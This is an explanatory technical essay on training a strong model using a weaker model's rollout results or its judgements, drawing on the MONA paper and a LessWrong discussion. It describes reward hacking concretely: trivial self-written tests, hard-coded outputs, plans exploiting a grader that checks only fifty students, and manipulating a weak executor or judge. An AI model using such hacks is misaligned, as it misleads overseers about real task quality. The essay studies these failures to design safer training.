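# Training a strong model on a weaker model's results or on the weaker model's judgement

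## The two training signals and where the comparison comes from

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by letting it act, scoring the result, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. When the model produces a plan rather than finished work, its trainers have to decide where the score should come from. One option is to use a second model that is less capable but easier to trust, perhaps because its developers have optimised it less heavily. The score can then come from the results the weaker model gets by carrying out the plan, or from its judgement of the plan.

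Suppose the task is to write a function that finds the median of a list of numbers. The strong model (the more capable one, which is in training) writes a plan of a few lines: sort the list, treat even and odd lengths separately, and return nothing for an empty list. The weak model can carry out this plan by writing the function. A grader then runs ten tests, eight pass, and the strong model receives a reward of 0.8. Alternatively, the weak model can rate the plan 7 out of 10 without writing any code, and the strong model receives the 7 as its reward. A weak model that carries out plans is an *executor*, and one that scores or compares them is a *judge*.

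Both numbers are scores for the same plan. The 0.8 depends on whether the executor understood the plan, whether it made an unrelated coding mistake, and whether the ten tests are any good, while the 7 depends on what the judge thinks a good plan looks like.

A *policy* is the rule a model uses to pick its next output given its input, and training changes this rule. A *reward* is the number that training assigns to an output. A *rollout* is one complete run of the task by the executor, from receiving the plan to the final result, and the *rollout reward* is the reward for one or more of these runs. A *preference score* is the judge's rating of a plan, or its choice between two plans, made without seeing any results. In most versions of either scheme, the weak model is *frozen*, meaning it stays unchanged while the strong model learns.

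A *value function* gives the total reward that a given policy can expect to collect from a given situation onward. The value therefore depends on who continues from that situation, just as a chess position can be winning for a grandmaster and lost for a beginner. A rollout reward is a noisy sample of a plan's value when the executor carries it out. A preference score is closer to a forecast of the plan's value, mixed with whatever else sways the judge.

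### Reward hacking in one step and in several

Designers ultimately care about the *true reward*, which is how well the result serves what they want, rather than either number. The *measured reward* is the score the task's grader gives. The median function might pass all ten tests and still fail on negative numbers, because nobody wrote a test for them. Nobody can measure the true reward directly in ordinary use. Experimenters approximate it with held-out checks, which are tests not used in training.

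Reward hacking is earning high measured reward through behaviour the designers do not want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper whose title is short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, distinguishes two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, a policy receives a high reward for an undesired action. In multi-step reward hacking, the policy earns a high total reward by following an undesired strategy over several steps, at least two of which are jointly necessary for that total, though none is sufficient alone. A step ends when the policy receives a reward or a response from the environment that it could react to, so a whole page of text may count as one step.

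Their coding experiment contains both kinds. A Gemini 1.5 Flash agent reads a programming problem in plain English and writes ten test cases for it. Another language model rates those tests for validity and correctness, but is not told to check how much of the problem they cover. The agent then writes the code, and its reward is the share of its own tests that the code passes. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent drifted towards writing tests that were correct but trivially easy. In a June 2025 interview with Daniel Filan, David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, described a typical case in which the test inputs an empty list and expects zero, and the code returns zero for any input. This is a multi-step hack because easy tests earn no reward by themselves, and code that always returns zero would fail decent tests.

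The single-step hack in the same environment is cruder. On its second turn, the agent can write code that recognises each test input and returns the expected output from a hard-coded list, which works no matter how thorough the tests are. The experimenters discouraged this by penalising long code.

Ordinary reinforcement learning earned more measured reward than MONA but did worse on held-out tests, in plots covering ten random seeds for each method. This clearly shows that the two kinds of reward can diverge, although Farquhar and colleagues built the environment to bring out the effect. Heavy prior training on code had left the model little room to improve, so they also told it in its prompt that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. They think the prompt affected what it explored.

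One reason to single out the multi-step kind is that there are far more sequences of actions than single actions. Early steps can also spoil the evaluation of later ones, as the easy tests do, and a long sequence can lead the agent into situations no human has seen before, where the overseer has little to go on except the reward itself. The argument is pragmatic, and it depends on designers keeping steps small enough to judge accurately, because a single step with large consequences is also hard to evaluate.

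That condition matters a lot for plans. For the strong model, a plan is one step, however many hours of work it leads to. A plan that merely impresses the judge is a single-step hack. Once an executor acts on the plan, a hack can be split between the plan and its execution.

### The ordinary objective and the MONA objective

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with its own reward and with the rewards that follow it. In a slightly simpler notation than the one Farquhar and colleagues use, the quantity to maximise at step $i$ is

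$$J_{\text{ordinary}} = r_i + \mathbb{E}\left[ \gamma\, r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-i} r_T \right]$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for the policy's action at step $i$, given the state, which is all the information the model has at that point. The bracket contains the rewards of all later steps, up to the last step $T$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks distant rewards, and at $\gamma = 1$ they count in full. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over the policy's later choices and the ways the environment might respond. The averaged sum is the value function again, with discounting, for the state that the action leads to. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total, $J_{\text{ordinary}}$.

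The MONA objective drops that sum and puts a forecast in its place:

$$J_{\text{MONA}} = r^I_i + r^A_i$$

The term $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward for the action at step $i$. The term $r^A_i$ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Neither term includes reward from later steps, so the optimisation is short-sighted ("myopic"), and any foresight the agent acquires has to come from the overseer.

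For example, suppose thorough tests earn 0.9 on the first step of the coding task, and the code then passes 60 per cent of them, for another 0.6. Trivial tests earn 0.8, and the code passes all of them, for another 1.0. Ordinary reinforcement learning with $\gamma = 1$ uses the totals, 1.5 and 1.8, and so pushes the agent towards trivial tests. MONA uses only the first step's reward, 0.9 or 0.8, and so pushes it towards thorough ones. Both methods receive the same feedback here, as they did in the paper's main experiments, where they differed only in whether later reward also counted towards earlier steps.

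The example depends on the gap between 0.9 and 0.8, and Filan pressed Lindner on this. If a rater checks only for correctness, trivial tests should score as well as thorough ones, and nothing in the MONA objective would then discourage them. Lindner answered that nothing would encourage trivial tests either, so the agent would stay near its initial habits. He added that the rating model probably scored fuller tests slightly higher, although its instructions mentioned only correctness, and that the team had not run a version with a pure correctness reward. He regards a slightly biased rater as a fair substitute for a human who finds a set of near-identical tests odd without knowing what is wrong with it. That seems reasonable, but it means the protection depends on the overseer at least slightly preferring the honest approach, or on the agent not initially preferring the dishonest one.

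The MONA objective limits what the agent has an incentive to control. In the paper's formal analysis, an agent has a *control incentive* over a quantity if it could score higher by controlling that quantity directly. An ordinary agent acting at step $i$ has a control incentive over the current and all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has one only over the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. The MONA agent gains nothing by preparing a hack for later, but it still gains by making its present action look good, including by misleading whoever gives the approval.

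Approval can take many forms, from a hand-written formula to a prediction market, but it should not depend on observing the action's results. A preference score can meet this restriction because the judge sees the plan but not its results. A rollout reward always violates it, however trustworthy the executor is, because the reward is based on those results.

The approval side of the comparison predates MONA. Farquhar and colleagues say that Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents has a similar conceptual target. Christiano imagined an overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur pursues no goal of his own in the outside world, and any concern for the future comes from Hugh's opinion. MONA turned this idea into a training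 objective that researchers could test against ordinary reinforcement learning.

### The exchange on LessWrong

The choice between asking a weak model and running it came up in comments on the LessWrong post on MONA (LessWrong is a web forum where people discuss AI alignment). Knight Lee, in a comment collected under *All of Knight Lee's Comments + Replies*, suggested a generalisation of MONA in which a relatively trusted but weaker model makes the decisions and a stronger, untrusted model learns to advise it. The adviser is rewarded when the weaker model likes the advice, regardless of whether the weaker model eventually succeeds. This is attractive because the strong model would earn no reward for hidden or incomprehensible reasons behind its advice.

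In the original version of the proposal, the weaker model could keep learning which advice worked. Replies in the thread objected that if trainers reward the weak model for solving the task, it will learn to accept whatever the strong model recommends and will stop being a constraint. The strong model then suggests the actions that maximise reward and the weak model carries them out, which is ordinary reinforcement learning with an extra part. One commenter argued that if the weak model stays frozen, the scheme is essentially MONA, because the strong model will learn to write advice that answers the weak model's questions before the weak model asks them. The commenter granted that the scheme depends largely on whatever reason one has for trusting the weak model, and later expressed some doubt about training the weak model by reinforcement learning at all. These objections are why the weak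 model is usually assumed to be frozen.

Another reply argued that, in the frozen case, training a model on whether it convinces a weaker one may lose much of the benefit of reinforcement learning. It added that only the weaker model could then act as the agent. The reply presented the first point as a heuristic that more thought might overturn.

Caleb Biddulph, a co-author of the MONA paper, then compared the proposal with "incremental steering", an idea from his earlier post *5 ways to improve CoT faithfulness* (CoT is chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). He wrote that both schemes push the strong model towards outputs that the weaker model can use. Incremental steering rolls out the weaker model and uses the resulting reward as the target, whereas the proposal asks the weaker model to rate the idea.

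He named one possible advantage over MONA: the signal is more firmly grounded in real-world outcomes. In the median example, a judge might give 9 out of 10 to a plan that relies on a nonexistent library function, while an executor's first run would reveal the error. He also named two drawbacks. The method is less sample-efficient, so the strong model needs more training experience to learn the same amount. It may also be vulnerable to the strong model manipulating the weak one into multi-step reward hacking. For instance, a plan might get the tests to pass by steering the executor towards a file that holds the expected outputs.

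Biddulph made the comparison in two sentences of a forum comment, without supporting data, and hedged two of his three claims. He called the grounding a "possible advantage" and qualified the claim about manipulation with "maybe", but stated the claim about lower sample efficiency without a hedge.

The commenter liked the idea for keeping written reasoning honest, but doubted that it would reduce reward hacking as MONA does, because the frozen weak model would have to reject bad subgoals very reliably. Otherwise the strong model would use part of its reasoning to steer the weak model towards them, since it would get more reward when this succeeded. In the MONA paper's loan-decision experiment, an agent that earned approval through a frozen model's rollouts learned to pass forbidden information to that model. The evidence for a risk of manipulation is therefore stronger than Biddulph's "maybe"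 suggests, at least for one constructed task.

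## How each signal is computed

With both signals, the strong model writes several plans for one task, each plan gets a score, and an update makes the higher-scoring plans more likely. The score is based either on the result the weaker model gets when it carries out the plan, or on the weaker model's judgement of the plan, without anyone carrying it out.

### The rollout reward

1. Pick a training task and have the strong model sample $G$ different plans for it.
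2. Give each plan, together with the task, to the frozen executor.
3. Run the executor $K$ times on each plan, always from the same starting point.
4. Grade the result of every run, which gives a reward $r_{g,k}$ for run $k$ of plan $g$.
5. Average the $K$ rewards for each plan.
6. Subtract a baseline, such as the average over all the plans.
7. Update the strong model and leave the executor as it was.

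In symbols, steps 5 and 6 are

$$R_g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r_{g,k}, \qquad A_g = R_g - b$$

where $R_g$ is the rollout reward, $b$ is the baseline and $A_g$ is the plan's *advantage*. The simplest update then moves the strong model's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} A_g \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(p_g \mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(p_g \mid x)$ is the probability that the strong model writes plan $p_g$ for task $x$, and $\nabla_\theta$ gives the change in the parameters that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. Training makes plans with a positive advantage more likely and plans with a negative advantage less likely.

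In the median function example, suppose there are three plans with two runs each. The first plan scores 0.8 and 0.6, the second 0.5 and 0.3, and the third 1.0 twice, so the averages are 0.7, 0.4 and 1.0. The baseline is 0.7, so the advantages are 0, −0.3 and +0.3. The gap between 0.8 and 0.6 comes from randomness in the executor. A larger $K$ averages out more of this randomness but requires more runs.

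The update does not use the executor's own probabilities, so trainers need no access to its internals. *How to Train Your Advisor* (2025) uses this property to train a small adviser on the results of a large commercial model available only through queries. This reverses the arrangement in which a weak executor constrains a strong planner, but the procedure is the same.

A raw success rate can mislead, because a capable executor may finish the task despite a poor plan. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish*, avoid this by using two frozen executors, an expert and a novice, with the same architecture and pretraining. Each attempts the task once with the plan and once without it. The plan's reward from one executor is

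$$\hat{R} = \mathbb{1}\left[r_{\text{with}} > r_{\text{without}}\right]\,(1+\alpha)^{\,n-m}$$

The first factor is 1 if the plan raised the task completion rate and 0 otherwise. The second favours short runs. Here $m$ and $n$ are the numbers of interactions with the environment with and without the plan, and $\alpha$ is set in advance. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the product is about 1.48 for a plan that turns a failure in 20 interactions into a success in 12. The planner's reward is the sum of this product over both executors, plus a point for correct formatting.

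Si and colleagues use the no-plan score as a threshold. Subtracting it from each plan's score would have no effect, because they compare plans within a group and the no-plan score is the same for every plan in that group, so it would cancel. Under the threshold, a plan that only shortens a run that would have succeeded anyway gets no reward from that executor, and one lucky run without a plan can eliminate the reward for the whole group.

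### The preference score

1. Pick a training task and have the strong model sample $G$ different plans for it.
2. Before anyone executes anything, show the judge the task and the plans, with instructions on what makes a plan good.
3. Ask the judge to rate each plan, or to choose between plans in pairs.
4. Convert any choices into one score per plan.
5. Subtract a baseline and update the strong model, as before.

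Someone may carry out a plan afterwards, for instance to reach the next step of a longer task, but the result does not change that plan's reward.

A rating can serve as the reward directly. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), a study of training on AI feedback, one method asks a language model to rate a text from 1 to 10. The reward uses the probability the model gives to each possible score, not just its top answer:

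$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

where $y$ is the text and $x$ is the input. If the judge puts 20 per cent on a 6, 50 per cent on a 7 and 30 per cent on an 8, the score is 7.1. Lee and colleagues then rescale it to lie between −1 and 1. The weighted average separates two plans that would both have received a plain 7.

The instructions can also break the rating into parts. In the MONA coding experiment, the judge first works out what each test should return, then compares its answer with the output the test expects. According to Farquhar and colleagues, a test scores 1 if its input is valid and its expected output is correct, 0.3 if only one of these holds, and 0 if neither does. The judge's score is the average over the tests. The judge and the agent started from the same public Gemini model, so this judge was not weaker than the model it scored.

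Choices between pairs need a conversion. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each plan a score $s$ and assumes that only the difference between two scores affects which plan wins:

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{e^{s_a}}{e^{s_a} + e^{s_b}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_a - s_b)}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that the judge prefers plan $a$ to plan $b$. Trainers find the scores that best fit the judge's choices by minimising

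$$-\sum_{(a,b)} \Big[\, q_{ab} \log P(a \succ b) + (1 - q_{ab}) \log P(b \succ a) \,\Big]$$

where $q_{ab}$ is the judge's stated probability of preferring $a$, or simply 1 or 0 if the judge only names a winner.

Suppose the judge gives plan $a$ a probability of 0.8 when $a$ comes first in the prompt and 0.6 when it comes second. Lee and colleagues ask in both orders and average the results, because the order biases the answer, especially with smaller judges. The average is $q_{ab} = 0.7$, so the score gap is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. Only gaps between scores matter, so trainers can centre the scores on zero and use +0.42 and −0.42 as rewards.

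The conversion fails if one plan wins every comparison with certainty, because the best-fitting gap between scores is then infinite, so trainers have to limit the scores or use the judge's probabilities instead of only its choices. The conversion also assumes that plans lie on a single scale. If the judge prefers $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$, each with probability 0.7, the fitted scores are all equal and the strong model learns nothing from the group. Language models do make inconsistent comparisons. For example, in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), a model checking whether answers were equivalent sometimes matched $a$ with $b$ and $b$ with $c$ but not $a$ with $c$.

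The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes two ways to use a language model's judgement. One is to ask the model for rewards during training, and the other is to collect its preferences first and fit a separate reward model to them. A separate reward model can become less accurate as the policy's outputs drift away from the kind it learned to score. When Lee and colleagues used judges of the same size in both methods, human raters preferred summaries from the direct method 60 per cent of the time. A planner's outputs also drift during training, although this comparison tested summaries rather than plans.

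### What the judge may see

The judge needs at least the task, the current state and the plan, and it may also get a reference answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) includes two prompts for a 1 to 10 rating. One shows only the request and the response, and the other adds a high-quality reference response for comparison. A reference plan written in advance contains no information about what the new plan will achieve, so the score is still a judgement made before the results are known. But if trainers choose the reference plan because it earned a high measured reward, a plan that hacked the reward could become the standard for new plans.

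Training on an unreliable judge's verdicts can make a model worse even when the judge has the correct answer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* reports training a small model on graduate-level mathematics with different automatic checkers, all of which had the correct answers. One checker agreed with human labels on about 83 per cent of a set of difficult cases, and training on its verdicts lowered the model's average score from 13.3 to 9.5. With a checker that agreed 95 per cent of the time, the average rose to 31.8. Two other checkers had disagreed on these cases, so the 83 per cent probably understates the first checker's accuracy on ordinary cases. Plans are harder still to judge because they seldom have one correct answer to check against.

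Farquhar and colleagues let the strong model explain why its plan is good, but they warn that this can make single-step reward hacking more likely, because the explanation gives the model another chance to persuade the judge.

Rohin Shah, the MONA paper's senior author, would also show the overseer the immediate result of an action when an agent is operating a computer. In the comments on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, he described an agent booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on "Menu" when the agent needed "Book", and seeing the page that opens would help the overseer avoid that mistake. He thought this was mostly safe. Showing the overseer more distant results, or a simulation of them, brings back the dependence on outcomes that the preference score avoids.

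### Whole plans or single steps

Trainers can score a whole plan or score each step as the strong model proposes it. Scoring the whole plan is simple, but good and bad steps get the same score. Scoring each step locates the mistake but requires more judgements or rollouts.

For approval, Farquhar and colleagues suggest starting from a natural unit, such as one turn of dialogue, and keeping each step safely smaller than any in which the agent could do unacceptable harm. Steps can also be too small to be worth judging. Shah suggested that a step for a computer-using agent might contain perhaps a hundred basic actions rather than one click. In an intermediate design, *M-step myopia*, ordinary rewards count for the next $M$ steps and the overseer's approval stands in for everything later. This usually improves performance but makes multi-step hacks more likely.

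An adviser that works step by step does not have to give advice at every step. *AdviSD* (2026), which trains an adviser for a frozen executor, describes a travel booking in which the adviser made recommendations on six of the executor's 13 responses and abstained on the rest. With this advice, the executor made a booking within the user's budget. Without it, the executor asked which class the user preferred and booked nothing.

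### Executing, continuing or revising

In the basic version, the weak model receives a plan and does all the work itself. It can also take over a piece of work that the strong model has begun, as in incremental steering. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, work out the reward for this case in mathematics problems. They call the model that takes over a *prover*, and they score a step by how much it changes the prover's chance of success:

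$$A^{\mu}(s, a) = Q^{\mu}(s, a) - V^{\mu}(s)$$

Here $\mu$ is the prover, $V^{\mu}(s)$ is its chance of reaching the correct answer from the solution so far, and $Q^{\mu}(s,a)$ is its chance once the strong model has added step $a$. If the prover succeeds in 30 per cent of its attempts without the step and 50 per cent with it, the step scores 0.2.

Whether this number is informative depends on the prover. A very strong prover succeeds from almost any step, so a step that merely restates the question and a step that resolves the main difficulty both score about zero. A very weak prover fails from almost any step, so both again score about zero. Using the model in training as its own prover gives the same update as training on final answers alone. A useful prover therefore has to differ from the model in training, but Setlur and colleagues find that it can be weaker.

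This reward is added to the ordinary reward for correct final answers, so the strong model still learns from its own success. A separate model learns from a stock of sampled rollouts to predict the prover's advantages, so each step doesn't need a new set of rollouts.

When the weak model continues the strong model's text instead of executing it, that text is already part of the solution. A long enough "step" can therefore leave the weak model with nothing to do but copy out the answer.

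A proposal on LessWrong has the weak model revise its own draft instead. A weak model, A, attempts a problem and sends its solution to a strong model, B, for feedback, or asks B questions about it. B also solves the problem and replies. A then writes a new solution, and B's reward is the improvement:

$$R_B = r(\text{A's new solution}) - r(\text{A's old solution})$$

The score of A's draft serves as a baseline for each task, so if the draft scores 0.4 and the revision 0.9, B earns 0.5. If the draft was already perfect, B cannot earn anything and can only make the answer worse. Praise earns B nothing unless it improves the answer, which the proposal presents as a protection against flattery. According to the proposal, B could still gain by nudging A towards a reward hack or a bias in the grader, but this would probably be noticeable because A would have to be talked into cheating or fail to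 see that the solution was a cheat. If A is weak, the worry is that it would miss the cheat, and the proposal reports no experiment on how often this would happen.

B could also earn its reward by giving A the full solution. To discourage this, the proposal adds a third model, C, which is weaker than A. C receives the problem, A's attempt and B's reply. If C can solve the problem with B's reply but not with A's attempt alone, B has made the problem too easy, and its training should favour hints over full solutions. But C might also succeed because B explained the difficulty unusually well, and penalising that would teach B to be obscure.

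### Why the weak model is usually frozen

The main reason, given in replies to Knight Lee's proposal, is that a weak model trained on the task's reward learns to follow all advice and stops being a constraint. Knight Lee questioned whether this would happen when the strong model's reward depends on the weak model's approval. Knight Lee argued that if the weak model accepted all advice, all advice would earn the maximum reward, and the strong model would have no incentive to give advice that works. The strong model would then produce impressive-sounding nonsense, the weak model would start failing, and its training would make it selective again. A commenter who shared the prediction admitted to assuming that the weak model gives high scores to the suggestions it follows, which nothing in its training requires. Knight Lee accepted the conclusion for an infinitely powerful weak model that optimizes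 only for reward, and the commenter accepted that a little training would leave the weak model somewhere in between, though neither could guarantee where.

Knight Lee may well be right that the weak model won't accept all advice, but the constraint still fails. A weak model that learns from task reward which advice to accept will favor advice that raises measured reward, so it will reject nonsense but accept a successful hack.

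Builders of planning systems often train the executor anyway, because their aim is performance. *WebAnchor* (2026) trains its executor to follow the plan, with a reward of 1 for an exactly correct final answer and 0 otherwise. *Memory Intelligence Agent* (2026) first trains the executor to understand and follow plans, then freezes it while training the planner. The executor's earlier training still rewarded compliance, and freezing can preserve an existing reason to trust the weak model but can't create one.

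A strong model that only has to convince a frozen judge may also lose some of the benefit of reinforcement learning. That benefit comes partly from the fact that checking an action is often easier than thinking of it, and according to Knight Lee, the loss depends on how far this is true of the task. If good ideas are easy to recognise, a frozen judge might work as well as the best reinforcement learning. If they are hard to recognise but still easier to recognise than to invent, the judge might need some training. If they are harder to recognise than to invent, neither a frozen judge nor a trained one helps. This objection applies mainly to the preference score, because a rollout reward comes from a grader that checks real results. The rollout reward is limited instead by what the frozen executor can carry out.

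Another objection was also about lost capability: only the weaker model could act as the agent in Knight Lee's scheme, whereas developers can apply MONA to their most capable model. Knight Lee thought the loss should be about the same, because a weaker model sets the strong model's reward in both schemes, and the weak model in his scheme may change the strong model's ideas but does not have to.

A judge is needed only during training, so a strong model trained on preference scores can then act by itself. A strong model trained on rollout rewards has learned to write for an executor, so developers would naturally deploy the two together. They could later attach a better executor. Si and colleagues did this when they paired their planner with GPT-5, and its average score on three benchmarks rose from 84.5 to 88.1. The reasons for trusting the original executor would not automatically apply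 to its replacement.

### Six ways to construct approval

The two signals are points on a longer scale. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways of producing the approval term in the MONA objective, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

1. The overseer predicts how it would finish the task itself after the agent's action, and approves the action if it would help. The agent can then earn approval only for plans that the overseer could complete.
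2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent does next. It only has to understand why the action helps. This is where the preference score belongs. Farquhar and colleagues expect it often to be the right choice, and their main experiments use it.
3. The overseer hands the prediction to something more capable, such as a prediction market or a research team. In the loan task, traders might spot the hidden nationality, correctly forecast a high reward and never mention the hack.
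4. The overseer finishes the task itself, in an accurate simulator or the real environment, and bases its approval on the reward it obtains. This is the rollout reward, with the executor in the overseer's place. It gives no credit for hacks that the executor would almost never complete, but full credit for those it completes without realising.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator and the overseer judges the consequences. With a perfect simulator, the incentives are much the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning. An imperfect one at least rules out hacks that rely on features of the real world that the simulator lacks.
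6. The overseer lets the whole task play out in the real environment and repeats the calculation of ordinary reinforcement learning. This is ordinary reinforcement learning under another name, with no safety benefit.

A signal's position on the list depends on how it is computed. The preference score moves towards the top if the judge is asked whether it could finish the task from here, rather than whether the plan is promising. The rollout reward moves towards the bottom if the executor closely resembles the strong model or is trained to obey it. The order is based mostly on argument, not experiments. Farquhar and colleagues tried the overseer's prediction and the frozen rollout with language models, and left it to others to map the rest of the scale in a realistic setting.

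## What the strong model learns from each signal

Training makes the strong model write more of whatever earns reward, so it helps to ask what each signal would measure if trainers could remove all the noise. With enough runs, the rollout reward settles on the measured reward that the executor can expect once it has the plan:

$$V^{E}(p) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r \mid \text{the executor carries out plan } p \,\right]$$

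The preference score settles on how well the judge believes things will go, which is the plan's actual prospects plus the judge's error:

$$s(p) = V(p) + b(p)$$

Here $V(p)$ is the plan's chance of success, which the judge estimates, and $b(p)$ is the judge's bias on that plan. Averaging many ratings removes the judge's inconsistency but not its bias. Averaging many rollouts removes luck, but the result still depends on the executor's abilities and the grader's quality.

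### Four plans

Suppose the task is to write a program that schedules exams so that no student has two at once. The strong model sometimes writes each of these plans:

- Plan A is ingenious. It recasts the task as a well-studied mathematical problem with an elegant solution, which the executor usually garbles.
- Plan B is plain. It places the largest exams first and checks for clashes after each one.
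- Plan C exploits a gap in the grader, which checks only the first fifty students, by avoiding clashes for those fifty and ignoring everyone else.
- Plan D is impressive but empty. It promises "adaptive multi-stage optimisation" and contains no usable instruction.

The numbers below are invented. For A, B and D, measured and true success are the same.

| Plan | Executor's measured success | Executor's true success | Strong model's true success | Judge's score |
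|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 95% | 0.5 |
| B | 70% | 70% | 80% | 0.7 |
| C | 90% | 10% | 10% | 0.3 |
| D | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.9 |

If the strong model initially writes all four equally often, the average rollout reward, which serves as the baseline, is 0.475. The advantages are then +0.425 for C, +0.225 for B, −0.275 for A and −0.375 for D. B and C both become more frequent at first, which raises the baseline. Once B and C are equally common and A and D have disappeared, the baseline is 0.8 and B's advantage is −0.1. Training converges on C, which has a measured success rate of 90 per cent and a true success rate of 10 per cent.

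The judge's average score is 0.6, which gives advantages of +0.3 for D, +0.1 for B, −0.1 for A and −0.3 for C. B again gains early and then loses, this time to D, and true success again ends at 10 per cent. All this assumes that the strong model samples C and D, which is more likely once it has learned how to steer the executor or what misleads the judge.

Fixing the flaw in either signal leads the strong model to B rather than A. With a grader that checks every student, C's rollout reward falls to 0.1 and B wins easily. With a judge that scores D at 0.1 for being empty, the average score is 0.4, so A and B both start with positive advantages, but B's is larger and A falls behind as the baseline rises towards 0.7.

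### Who carries out the plan after training

Whether missing A is a mistake depends on the deployment. If the strong model will keep writing plans for the same executor, B is the right answer, because A would succeed only 20 per cent of the time. In that case, a rollout reward with a sound grader measures what the developers need.

If the strong model will work alone, A would succeed 95 per cent of the time and B 80 per cent, so training on either signal lowers the success rate by 15 percentage points. A better judge could recover this loss, but more rollouts could not, because they would only measure the weak model's 20 per cent success rate with A more precisely. The correct forecast for A in this deployment is 0.95, which would put A just ahead of D at 0.9. The judge's 0.5 might reflect uncertainty about whose success it should predict. If it were asked to predict its own success, its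 forecast should be close to 0.2.

The strong model can also change the plan to suit the executor. If it breaks plan A into explicit instructions and the executor's success rises from 20 to 75 per cent, the rewritten plan A will earn a higher rollout reward than plan B. So plans are limited by what the executor can do with the best available explanation, which may be much more than it can do with a terse one. A strong model working alone gains little from such explanations, although a human reading the plan might find them helpful.

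### A guarantee in measured reward

An appendix to the MONA paper contains a proof that bears directly on the rollout reward. Farquhar and colleagues consider an expert policy $\pi$, which need not be optimal, and let the approval for an action be the measured reward that the expert could expect to collect from the next state onward. Adding the immediate reward gives

$$Q_\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[V_\pi(s')\right]$$

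where $s'$ is the next state. This is the expected total if the agent takes one action and the expert then takes over. Let $\pi'$ be the policy that chooses the action with the highest $Q_\pi$ in every state. The claim is that $\pi'$, acting alone from start to finish, collects at least as much measured reward as the expert would. The proof is the standard one for policy improvement:

1. In any state, the expert's own expected reward $V_\pi(s)$ is the average of $Q_\pi(s,a)$ over the actions the expert might take. A maximum is never below an average, so the action that $\pi'$ chooses has a $Q_\pi$ of at least $V_\pi(s)$.
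2. Taking one action with $\pi'$ and then handing over to the expert is therefore at least as good as leaving the expert in charge throughout.
3. The same comparison holds in the next state, so letting $\pi'$ take the second action as well cannot lower the expected total.
4. Repeating this up to the last step leaves nothing for the expert to do.

Written out, with $r_i$ for the rewards that $\pi'$ collects:

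$$V_\pi(s_1) \le \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + V_\pi(s_2)\right] \le \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + r_2 + V_\pi(s_3)\right] \le \dots \le \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \dots + r_T\right] = V_{\pi'}(s_1)$$

The conditions are demanding. The approval must equal the exact expected value of the expert's continuation. The agent must find the best action in every state it reaches, choosing from options that include the expert's own. The state must contain everything that affects what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues describe the result as a one-step improvement on the expert, where perfect imitation would be a zero-step improvement. If the expert is already optimal, the new policy is optimal too.

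The proof does not establish how large the gain is, and step 1 allows it to be zero. *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (2025) reports the gain in backgammon for a program that plays out each candidate move many times with a fixed base player, then chooses the move with the best average result. This cut the base player's losses from imperfect play by as much as 80 per cent or more, depending on how extensive the search was, and stronger base players seemed to benefit proportionally more. However, backgammon has an exact rule for who has won, so the measured reward is the same as the true reward.

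When the strong model writes a whole plan and hands it to the executor, step 2 is the only part of the proof needed. Deploying the strong model alone requires the full chain, in which the expert's continuation value guides every action. If training covered only planning, the strong model carries out the plan with its existing habits, which the theorem does not cover.

#### Why the guarantee does not extend to true reward

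Suppose the executor, on its own, would follow plan B 60 per cent of the time and plan D 40 per cent. Its expected success, whether measured or true, is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46. Choosing C raises measured success to 0.9, as the theorem guarantees, but lowers true success to 0.1. This can happen because Step 1 compares the maximum measured reward only with the average measured reward, so the plan with the highest measured reward can have any true reward.

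The approval in this theorem is an ideal rollout reward, the kind that brought multi-step hacking back in the loan experiment. Replacing the rollouts with a perfect forecast of the same number would reward the same hacks. A judge protects against plan C only to the extent that it scores plans by what the designers want, rather than by predicting the reward the grader will give.

#### What a biased judge does to it

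With an imperfect judge, let $\hat{Q}$ be its estimate of $Q_\pi$, never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$. The action $\hat{a}$ that looks best to the judge may differ from the best action $a^*$, but only so far:

$$Q_\pi(s,\hat{a}) \;\ge\; \hat{Q}(s,\hat{a}) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; \hat{Q}(s,a^*) - \varepsilon \;\ge\; Q_\pi(s,a^*) - 2\varepsilon$$

Each step can therefore lose up to $2\varepsilon$ compared with the exact version, and $T$ steps can lose up to $2\varepsilon T$. In the exam example, the judge overrates D by 0.8, so the bound allows a loss of 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, which guarantees nothing. The harm comes from errors that differ between plans, since a judge that overrated every plan by 0.8 would leave the ranking unchanged.

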